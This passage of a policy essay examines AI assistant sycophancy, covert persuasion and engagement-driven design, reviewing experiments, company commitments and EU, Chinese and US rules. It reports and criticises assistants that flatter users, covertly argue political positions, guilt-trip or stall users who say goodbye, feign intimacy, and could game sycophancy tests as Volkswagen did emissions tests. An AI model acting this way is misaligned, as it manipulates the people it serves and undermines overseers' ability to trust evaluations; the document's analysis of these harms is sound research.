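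### An adviser who expects a second opinion

An adviser who is unsure whether someone will also ask a second adviser can give distorted advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Suppose a financial adviser thinks a client should save $1,000 a month and expects the client's AI assistant to recommend $1,200. The client also initially thinks $1,000 is right, and gives equal weight to their own view and each piece of advice.

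If the client is certain to ask the assistant, the adviser can say $800, and the client ends up at exactly $1,000. If there is only an even chance that the client will ask, the adviser does best to say about $938. The client then settles on $969 without the assistant's advice and $1,046 with it, so the figure is wrong either way. The adviser gives slanted advice despite wanting what is best for the client.

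Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. Those who received advice from two AI sources used both, but still gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. Slanting one source to offset the other's error improved the final forecasts on average but didn't remove the error. When getting the second source's advice took an extra step, some people never tried.

### Persuasion that users resist

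In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Other assistants didn't share this slant, so users could easily see that something was wrong. A more careful company might try to influence its users without their noticing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

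Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert version had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. Even among users who heard its arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

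Users of the covert version were more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, although they sent about as many messages during the study as other participants. Velez and colleagues were paying people to use the assistant, which may explain why they kept using it. In a real market, some of them might have switched to a rival.

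Competition may therefore restrain this kind of persuasion better than it restrains flattery. The assistant in the experiment argued against what its users believed, and they liked it less for that. A company that tries to shift its users' politics this way risks losing them to another assistant. Users have less reason to leave a flattering assistant, because it supports what they already believe.

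### Who gains when both sides use AI

An opposing voice is a weak check on a persuader if it is much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in almost 19,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

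The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So a campaign that relies on volunteers could lose to one that uses AI, even if the volunteers have the better case. But most of the effect fades, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

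If both campaigns use equally capable AI, the advantage may largely cancel out, but both would still have to pay for it. Much of the effect of rival presidential candidates' television advertising cancelled out in the same way. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026) argues that any advantage in such arms races is likely to be temporary, while AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. In the detergent example, the advertising agencies would profit in the same way. Sellers who manipulate assistants' recommendations also face a prisoner's dilemma.

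Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could gain influence as well as income, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose two campaigns with opposite aims use the same model, which its maker has trained to avoid criticising the AI industry. The campaigns' opposing slants may offset each other, but voters will hear little criticism of the industry from either side. To hear it, they would need a campaign that uses another company's model, and that company may have the same reason to avoid such criticism.

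## Limits one developer can adopt

Comparing assistants doesn't protect users from a slant that all of them share, but any company can remove the slant from its own product without waiting for its rivals. It can change how it trains and tests its assistant, forbid particular tactics, or tell users enough to correct for the slant themselves.

### Keeping approval and engagement out of training

Flattery gets into an assistant during training, when a company rewards answers that users like or that bring them back. A company can leave those signals out and so address flattery before rivals have any to match. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it moved in this direction after an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. It changed how it uses feedback and says it is trying to measure whether answers are useful in the long term, as well as whether people liked them at the time.

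It matters which signals the company removes. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) separates them by how well they track the user's interests. Training on a sign of real benefit, such as whether the user's code ran, does not conflict with those interests. A sign of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up, is an imperfect substitute for benefit. Training on retention, such as a renewed subscription, ties the company's decisions about the assistant to its own income.

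A ban on training with retention data would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because the new training signal that OpenAI partly blamed was the thumbs-up. The limit also has to cover how a developer chooses between versions, because the winning version in OpenAI's tests on users was the one that brought people back most often.

Some sycophancy would probably remain even then. Lange points out that human raters reward agreement whatever the company's business model. And in Cheng and Reshidi's model, users' checking habits can make flattery profitable.

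### Testing before release

A developer can use a sycophancy test to help decide whether to release a model. OpenAI had no such test when it released the flattering update in April 2025, although its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode as an example of the gap between such documents and what models do.

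OpenAI has since measured how well its models follow the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o scored 72 percent, GPT-5 Instant 82 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant 84 percent. Among models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5 Thinking scored 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These scores cover everything from safety to writing style, so a model could score well overall and still flatter its users.

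A sycophancy test can also measure the wrong thing. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, among the parts of a chatbot's sycophancy they compared, the share of supporting arguments best predicted people's choices and flattering language predicted them least. A company could pass a test that counts compliments by deleting "great question" from its assistant's replies, even if the assistant still left out the reasons against a plan.

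Users' opinions of an assistant are also a poor guide to its influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, warns against using trust or likeability to judge whether an AI has changed someone's decision, and recommends measuring how far people move from their initial judgement.

A developer can test for flattery by presenting the same facts twice, once as someone who leans towards opening a café and once as someone who leans against it. An assistant that supports both has flattered at least one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the café is a good idea. This is fairer than counting how often the assistant agrees, because users are sometimes right. Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 opening messages already come in such pairs, though a company would have to add longer conversations.

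### Forbidding particular tactics

Banning a tactic lowers persuasive intensity in the conversation itself. Making users feel guilty for leaving is one of the easier tactics to ban, because a company can search for what its assistant says after users say goodbye. A company may also lose little by banning messages that beg users to stay or describe grabbing them, given the backlash that De Freitas and colleagues measured.

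But a ban on guilt wouldn't cover the "one more thing" tactic, which is more effective. Under a broader rule, the assistant would let people go once they have said goodbye, unless they seem to be in danger.

False intimacy is harder to define, since a kind tone isn't false in itself. A company could forbid claims it can't support, such as the assistant saying it felt lonely while the user was away. Lange would also limit an assistant's promises to those the company can keep. An assistant shouldn't tell someone it will always be there if its maker may retire the model next year.

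An effective limit on hidden sponsorship has to keep sponsors out of the assistant's answers, because in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels on promoted books made little difference once the chatbot was arguing for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise this. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements are labelled, kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* also rules out advertisements next to conversations.

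### Telling users what the assistant is trying to do

A company can also leave an assistant persuasive but help users discount what it says, though the effect depends on what the company tells them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and to hide its intent to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

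| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions cut persuasion by almost 7 points, and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies in the study. People who had read the instructions argued back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no notice, so the drop in persuasion wasn't due to people leaving the conversation early.

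A general warning about chatbots may help protect users from persuasion even if it doesn't tell them which side a particular chatbot will argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political topic with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Overall, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave them no significant extra protection.

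The American warnings reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with almost 7 for the British disclosure. But in both studies, people became more careful when they learned that a chatbot might have a motive. Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point in the American experiments, which wasn't statistically significant. That should reassure a company that worries about scaring customers away.

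A company that discloses its own methods takes a bigger risk. After reading the chatbot's instructions, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An AI company that told users "we chose this version because people came back to it more often" could look worse than a rival that chose its version the same way and didn't disclose it.

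### From political arguments to everyday flattery

These results probably overstate how well a notice would protect people from flattery. In the American experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's view unless they had started near the middle, so a warning gave most people a reason to keep their existing view. To heed a warning about flattery, people would have to doubt their own opinion just as a chatbot is supporting it. But this explanation isn't certain, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure worked less well on people who already favoured the policy.

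More direct evidence is discouraging. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warnings about flattery and found that they did little to reduce its influence. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* clearly noticed that the AI was using information about them, but their rankings of the options still moved towards its advice.

The setting is different too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their most persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to achieve outside a paid survey. A campaign has to find people willing to argue about housing policy for that long, but users already bring their own problems to a flattering assistant every day. They would also see any warning every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. Neither experiment tested a second exposure.

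A disclosure or warning is therefore best suited to an assistant that argues for a sponsor or a campaign. For sycophancy, changing the answers seems more promising.

### Less flattering settings

A setting that reduces flattery affects which assistant people choose, because they can change the setting instead of switching to another assistant. But a cooler tone alone may not reduce the assistant's influence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that a neutral assistant persuaded people at least as much as any version tailored to them, and that people followed it over expert advice.

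Since supporting arguments matter more than compliments, the setting should change which arguments the assistant gives. A developer could base it on the neutral assistant in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, which presented several points of view without being told to sound colder. With such a setting, the would-be café owner could keep a friendly assistant that also brings up the rent.

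*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, suggests an assistant could openly signal when it is adapting to the user. For instance, it might say that it has softened its criticism even though the user's last message contained no new facts. People could then enjoy a supportive conversation and still know how seriously to take it.

The default matters more than the option to change it, because people who don't notice flattery have no reason to look for a way to turn it off. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes avoiding sycophancy as a default that users can override. Someone who wants only praise for a poem can ask for it, and will know that the feedback is positive because they asked.

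### Whether developers owe users loyalty

All these limits are voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become expensive. Lange argues that developers already have an obligation to put users first, as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions on another person's behalf and must not favour their own interests over that person's.

Lange argues that the developer has power over users because it controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users can't inspect its training and come to depend on it as they confide in it over months. The developer takes on a fiduciary duty because it has also invited users' trust by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for them. Without that invitation, power and dependence wouldn't be enough, since employers have both over their staff without being fiduciaries. Terms of service that deny any such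 commitment don't cancel the invitation. On this view, a general chatbot that someone has used and personalised for months can create the duty just as a companion app can.

A fiduciary can be disloyal without doing harm. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from breaks her duty even if the investment does well. This matters for AI because the evidence that assistants take time from sleep or friends is still weak. If Lange is right, a company that adjusts its assistant to keep people coming back has a conflict of interest even if no one can show that this harms users.

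The company would have to eliminate the conflict if it could. Otherwise it would have to keep the conflict from influencing decisions, for example by separating the people responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and by letting independent reviewers see the records. If that failed, it would have to stop the activity. Lange admits that separation is harder here than in financial advice, where the adviser's commission is at least distinct from the advice. An AI company may be training its assistant on the same measure that its income depends on.

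Lange also discusses Khan and Pozen's objections to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the companies' business, that a duty to so many users would be hard to enforce, and that the flattering title of fiduciary could hinder stronger measures. Lange responds by confining the duty to assistants that people rely on over a long period and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This response narrows the objections without fully answering them, since a company that profits from engagement could still call itself loyal and use that label to argue against stricter rules.

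### Warmth, agreement and useful persuasion

Adults may want a warm assistant, and a company that makes it less warm for their own good overrules them about their private lives. Futurism's *What Obsession?* describes how OpenAI underestimated some users' attachment to GPT-4o when it withdrew the model. On Lange's account, a company that wants to change an assistant people rely on should warn them, explain why, allow time for the transition and offer alternatives where it can. So a company could wrong someone by flattering them into dependence, and wrong them again by taking the assistant away overnight.

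A ban on all persuasion would also rule out good advice. Someone who has chest pain and insists it's only indigestion needs an assistant that will argue with them. OpenAI says that when a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and leave the decision to them. That is sensible for a relationship but would be dangerous for the person with chest pain. The Model Spec more usefully distinguishes steering users "with an agenda", which OpenAI wants its models to avoid, from critical feedback, which it wants them to give when appropriate.

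Two questions could help identify an agenda. Would the user still want the assistant to persuade them if they knew exactly what it was trying to achieve? And would the company still want the assistant to do so if the company made no money from the user coming back? The persuasion serves the user's own aims if both answers are yes, and serves retention if the second is no.

| What the assistant does | Would an informed user want it? | Would the company want it if return visits earned nothing? |
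|---|---|---|
| Urges someone with chest pain to get medical help | Yes | Yes |
| Talks a smoker who asked for help out of a cigarette | Yes | Yes |
| Supports a café plan that it would also defend to a sceptic | Yes | Yes |
| Says "one more thing" when the user is leaving | Probably not | No |
| Leaves out the rent increase to keep the user in a good mood | No | No |
| Invites a lonely user to talk again tomorrow | Perhaps | Unclear |

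The lonely user is the hard case, because both the user and the company may want the invitation. A company could investigate by building two versions of its assistant, selecting one by how often people return and the other by whether people say, some weeks later, that the assistant helped them do what they had set out to do. If the invitations become common only in the version selected for return visits, they probably serve the company. Later reports are imperfect evidence, since a flattered user may still be grateful a month afterwards. Where the company can check results, such as whether the person with chest pain saw a doctor, it should prefer those.

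### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's public commitments restrict time spent more clearly than they restrict retention. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its Model Spec commits it to improving answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though OpenAI judges which time is beneficial. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has also suggested breaks during long sessions, which limits total use and not only OpenAI's share of it.

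But OpenAI still tracks how often people come back. The tracking becomes a conflict of interest, under Lange's classification, once the company uses the figures to shape the assistant. The promise about time spent wouldn't stop OpenAI from choosing the version people return to most often.

Advertising gives OpenAI a growing reason to care how much people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay for each view or click, so more conversations give OpenAI more chances to earn. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August 2026 to more than 100,000 in October. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence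 answers is meant to rule out such training, but users can't check whether OpenAI keeps it.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI tries to keep advertisements out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people. If this works, the company has less incentive to keep a distressed person talking, because it earns no advertising money by doing so, although it may still keep a subscriber.

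Anthropic allows no advertising in Claude. It argues that even advertisements separate from the answers would reward the company for longer and more frequent use, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The ban removes this conflict of interest, but Anthropic still earns money from subscriptions, and flattery might persuade a subscriber to renew. The company says it will be open about its reasons if it ever has to reconsider the ban.

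### When restraint costs users and when it wins them

Anthropic has used its restraint to attract customers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic is betting that people will choose an assistant for what its maker refuses to do. It is easier to attract customers by refusing ads than by refusing flattery, because anyone can see whether an assistant shows ads.

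Whether a company gains or loses by flattering less than its rivals depends on how many users go each way. Let s be its share of users, ℓ the fraction of its own users who leave because they miss the flattery, and g the fraction of its rivals' users who switch to it because they prefer honesty. Restraint wins users if

g(1 − s) > ℓs,

and costs users if the left side is smaller. In the earlier payoff table, the company that held back alone lost users because nobody switched to it.

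How easily a company can replace the users it loses through restraint depends heavily on its size. Suppose restraint drives away 10 percent of its users. If it has a tenth of the market, it can replace them by attracting about 1.1 percent of its rivals' users. If it has 60 percent of the market, it needs to attract 15 percent of them. A small company can therefore sustain a degree of honesty that would lose the market leader millions of users, but the leader's choice affects far more people.

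A developer that adopts these limits is likely to lose most where people choose an assistant by how a conversation feels and can't tell honesty from coldness, as with companion apps or advice about a quarrel. What it gains depends on whether people can recognise an honest assistant before they choose one, which is easier for a programmer or a hospital.

Restraint could also bring in people who use no assistant for personal matters. Noshin and colleagues found many users who believed that flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Some users had stopped discussing emotional matters with AI. A company they trusted could win them back without taking anyone from a rival.

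But they would need a reason to believe it. A rival can publish the same promises and keep choosing whichever version brings people back, and for a long time its users may notice only that the assistant is pleasant. Disclosures have the same weakness, since they depend on what the company chooses to report. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that they should be binding and open to audit.

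## Limits that bind all competitors

A company's promise to flatter less binds only that company, while a law also binds its rivals, so no company loses users by being the first to cut back. In the same way, nobody in Stützel's hall loses their view if everyone sits down at once. A common rule is therefore the usual remedy for a paradox of competition, and companies harmed by the competition have good reason to ask for one.

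### Which companies would want a rule

AI companies have less reason than detergent makers to ask for a shared limit, because flattery mostly harms users. But they could still gain from one. In the earlier example, two companies compete for attention worth 100 and lose users if persuasive intensity goes above 30. If each unit of intensity costs 1, both choose 25 and earn 25. A rule that held both to 10 would raise their profits to 40. People might talk less to assistants that flatter less, but the companies would still support the rule unless the total value of attention fell by more than 30.

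If flattery costs only 0.1 per unit of intensity, both companies go up to 30 and earn 47 each. The same rule would raise their profits only to 49 each, so even a small loss of use, a fall of more than 4 in total attention, would lead them to oppose it.

The lobbying over European rules on addictive design fits this pattern. *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* (2026), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, accuses large technology companies of joining forces to protect their business models. The allegation is mainly about social media, and companies can also oppose a law because it is vague or expensive to follow.

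A company that has already accepted some restraint may want its competitors bound too. When eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. A law requiring the same measures of everyone would demand little change from OpenAI and more from its less careful rivals.

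### Four rules in the same contest

A government can ban particular tactics, cap measured sycophancy, make companies pay for harm, or make extra use less valuable to them. The table shows the effect of each on the two companies whose flattery costs 0.1 per unit, assuming total attention stays the same.

| Rule | Intensity of each company | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 47 |
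| Ban on a tactic that supplies half the intensity | 15 to 30 | 48.5 to 47 |
| Cap at 10 | 10 | 49 |
| Charge of 2.4 per unit of intensity | 10 | 25 |
| Attention worth half as much | 30 | 22 |

The range for the ban depends on how much companies replace the banned tactic with others. The cap and the charge reduce intensity to the same level, but each company pays 24 under the charge, so the industry would much prefer the cap.

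A small charge on flattery would not reduce it. At 0.5 per unit, the government would collect 15 from each company, and both would still flatter as much as users tolerate. Halving the value of attention would also fail, because that value would have to fall below 12 before either company flattered less. These results depend on the assumption that flattery is very cheap, and weaker measures would do more if it were expensive.

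### Banning named tactics

A ban on a specific tactic is the easiest rule to check. A regulator could test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without asking any company for its records. Compliance also costs little, so a ban does little to protect large companies from new competitors.

When a rule bans one tactic, another can replace it. An app that may no longer beg users to stay can say "one more thing" instead. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because training that still rewards replies that keep people talking will tend to favor whichever permitted reply works best.

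The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, tries to address tactics that companies substitute for banned ones. It includes a blacklist of deceptive designs that the Commission could extend without a new law, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The blog expects a dispute over how much the Commission may add. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also point to an anti-circumvention article that bans any conduct undermining the new digital rules. Even so, a regulator needs months to add a tactic to a list, while OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions in one night to reduce flattery.

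### Capping sycophancy

A cap on flattery covers any form of it that someone can measure. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes three studies that measured it in different ways. In one, Fanous and colleagues disputed models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine, and found sycophancy in 58 percent of interactions. Gemini had the highest rate, at 62 percent, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 57 percent. But they also counted cases where the user was right and the model was right to give way.

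GPT-4o could fail a cap on how often a model approves of what users have done, which Cheng and colleagues counted, but pass a cap on how much it makes users' political views more extreme. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, an ordinary version of GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme those views were, while a chatbot instructed to validate them made them 2.7 percentage points more extreme. That harm seemed to come from one-sided facts rather than from the validation itself.

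The paired test described earlier, which presents the same café plan from opposite sides, would suit a regulator better. Companies would still train their models to do well on it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. A regulator would therefore need to keep its questions secret and change them often. It would also have to test the app people use, with its memory switched on, since a model that is frank with strangers may flatter someone it has talked to for months.

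Companies that met the cap could still compete through reminders, simulated affection or assistants that act hurt when users say goodbye. Testing also has a fixed cost, which favours large companies. If it costs €1 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays one cent per user, and a company with 100,000 users pays €10 per user.

Exempting small companies from limits would help newcomers but could also exempt some of the most manipulative products. The EU KIDS Act, a proposed law on children's online safety, would only partly exempt them. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, reports that small companies would have to assess a chatbot's risks before release but wouldn't have to monitor them afterwards. Yet emotional dependence may only become visible after weeks of use.

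### Making companies pay for harm

If companies had to compensate users for harm, nobody would need to define flattery in advance. Each company knows its own product best and could look for the cheapest way to make it safer. Such a rule can also cost a careful company less than the charge in the table. For example, if harm began at an intensity of 10 and companies paid 2.4 only for each unit above that, they would stop at 10 and pay nothing.

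Courts handle some harms much better than others. A family can sue over a death and produce the conversations that came before it. The café owner would have to show that the assistant caused the loss, that honest advice would have changed the decision, and that the location wasn't to blame. Someone who has become slightly less satisfied with their friends has no realistic claim, even if the same has happened to millions of others. If only one harmed user in twenty gets compensation, companies will count only a twentieth of users' losses as their own cost, unless courts award more than the loss.

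Companies would probably concentrate on preventing the harms that lead to lawsuits. They might add crisis helplines and detect suicidal messages, which would be worthwhile, but keep flattering everyone else. Fear of a large judgment may keep small newcomers out of the market, but a newcomer with few assets may take more risks than a large company because it can't pay more than it has.

A tax wouldn't require users to prove anything, but taxing flattery would require measuring it, just as a cap would. Hours of use are easier to measure, but taxing them would give companies a reason to shorten conversations, including useful ones, and no reason to make them more honest.

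### Changing what use is worth

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a government could change how companies earn money from use instead of regulating design. Advertising is the obvious place to start, because a regulator can see advertisements and inspect companies' accounts far more easily than it can judge whether praise is sincere.

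The Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data such as health information. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission had preferred a wider ban in its impact assessment, on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the Act's article on advertising doesn't include it. This matters for AI assistants because people often tell them when they are lonely or frightened.

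Advertising rules wouldn't cover subscriptions, though. One wavering subscriber is worth as much to OpenAI, on the earlier estimate, as longer conversations with more than a thousand average users. The rules also wouldn't stop sycophancy that arises because human raters like agreement. And they could hurt new companies that need advertising to offer a free version, while a rich competitor can give its assistant away at a loss.

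Easier switching would help newcomers. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal that would put a termination button on every online subscription and stop free trials from turning into paid plans without the user's active acceptance. For users of assistants, losing the history they have built up may be a bigger obstacle to leaving than finding the cancel button. A right to move that history to a rival would make a head start in flattery less valuable, because the company could no longer rely on the history to keep users.

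Easier switching rewards honesty if users leave assistants that give bad advice, but it rewards flattery if they leave assistants that criticise them. In the contest model, when flattery costs 1 per unit, doubling users' responsiveness to flattery from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles each company's intensity of flattery from 5 to 10. Easier switching is therefore safer when combined with a limit on flattery than when used instead of one.

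### What the law covers in December 2026

Existing laws deal mainly with AI companions, children and serious harm. The table shows how they treat ordinary sycophancy, such as unearned praise for a business plan.

| Law or proposal | Status | Products covered | Ordinary sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | All AI systems | Nearly always outside |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Online interfaces of all traders | Unclear |
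| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Companions and general chatbots accessible to minors | Covered only if it helps create emotional dependence |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | In force since July 2026 | Services with sustained emotional interaction | Covered if excessive |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Outside |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | AI companions | Outside |

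#### The European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The same article bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if the harm is significant or reasonably likely to be. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

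A companion that begs a user to stay may well be manipulative, but another minute of conversation isn't significant harm. The café owner's lost savings might be, but it would be hard to show that praise the model learned from users' ratings was a purposefully manipulative technique. The Act's threshold is far higher than that of the duty of loyalty Lange proposes, which a company can break without harming anyone. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that most chatbots face only minimal obligations under the Act.

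The Digital Fairness Act could reach further because it wouldn't require significant harm. Its general ban covers interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It also treats a decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony and colleagues point out. Consumer law could therefore cover delayed goodbyes even when nobody buys anything. Whether the ban covers sycophancy depends on whether an assistant's answers count as part of its interface, a term that usually refers to things like buttons and menus. The blacklisted designs that Stanciuc mentions include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups, all of which are easier to identify than a flattering answer.

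Adults would also get the right to switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them for that purpose or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The objection is especially strong for sycophancy, because people often don't notice it. A company would also have trouble building an off switch for it, because sycophancy affects every answer and isn't a separate feature like a notification.

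ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposes the proposal, arguing that no clinical evidence shows such features to be addictive and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. ITIF is right that enjoyment and heavy use don't prove addiction. But a regulator can object to pleading messages shown to people who try to leave an app without proving that the app is addictive, just as it can ban false claims that only two hotel rooms are left.

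According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The figure covers everything from subscription traps to video games and doesn't separate out the harm due to AI assistants. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet taken positions, and the law would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. Until then, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices remains in force. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive already covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale, but that it predates the attention economy.

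*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act is more specific about AI assistants. Companies would have to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their assistants also couldn't use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

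Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, so a company would have to predict the combined effect of many messages before release. The proposal also doesn't expressly address training, which produces much of the agreeable behaviour, and it wouldn't help the adult with the café plan.

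#### China

China's rules are the only ones here that mention flattery. They forbid providers from pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or harming users' real relationships, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) ("China implements rules on humanlike AI interaction"). Providers also may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. The rule about goals could cover a company's training choices, which a ban on particular messages can't.

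Another provision bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and damages their rights and interests, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The newspaper's wording of the clause on pandering can also be read as covering only pandering that damages the user's real relationships. On that reading, the clause would not cover flattery that ruins a business but leaves friendships intact.

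The rules apply only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research, so they may not protect someone whose work assistant flatters them when asked to assess a café plan. This distinction is hard to draw because people use the same general chatbot for both work and comfort.

The rules also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when a user shows signs of dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports, without giving a reason, that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's major AI platforms, had recently suspended their AI agent features. If the rules were the cause, they led large companies to withdraw features as well as change them, which could leave more of the market to companion specialists. An official at a Chinese standards institute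 told *Economic Information Daily* that regulators still needed to work out more detailed measures and standards. These will presumably have to specify how much pandering is excessive.

#### The United States

California and New York regulate AI companions mostly by requiring reminders and safeguards. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft that companies take steps to prevent companions from rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging more use. New York's law also requires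 a procedure for suicidal users, and reminders every three hours for users of any age. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law limits agreement or praise, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the reminders won't do much against flattery.

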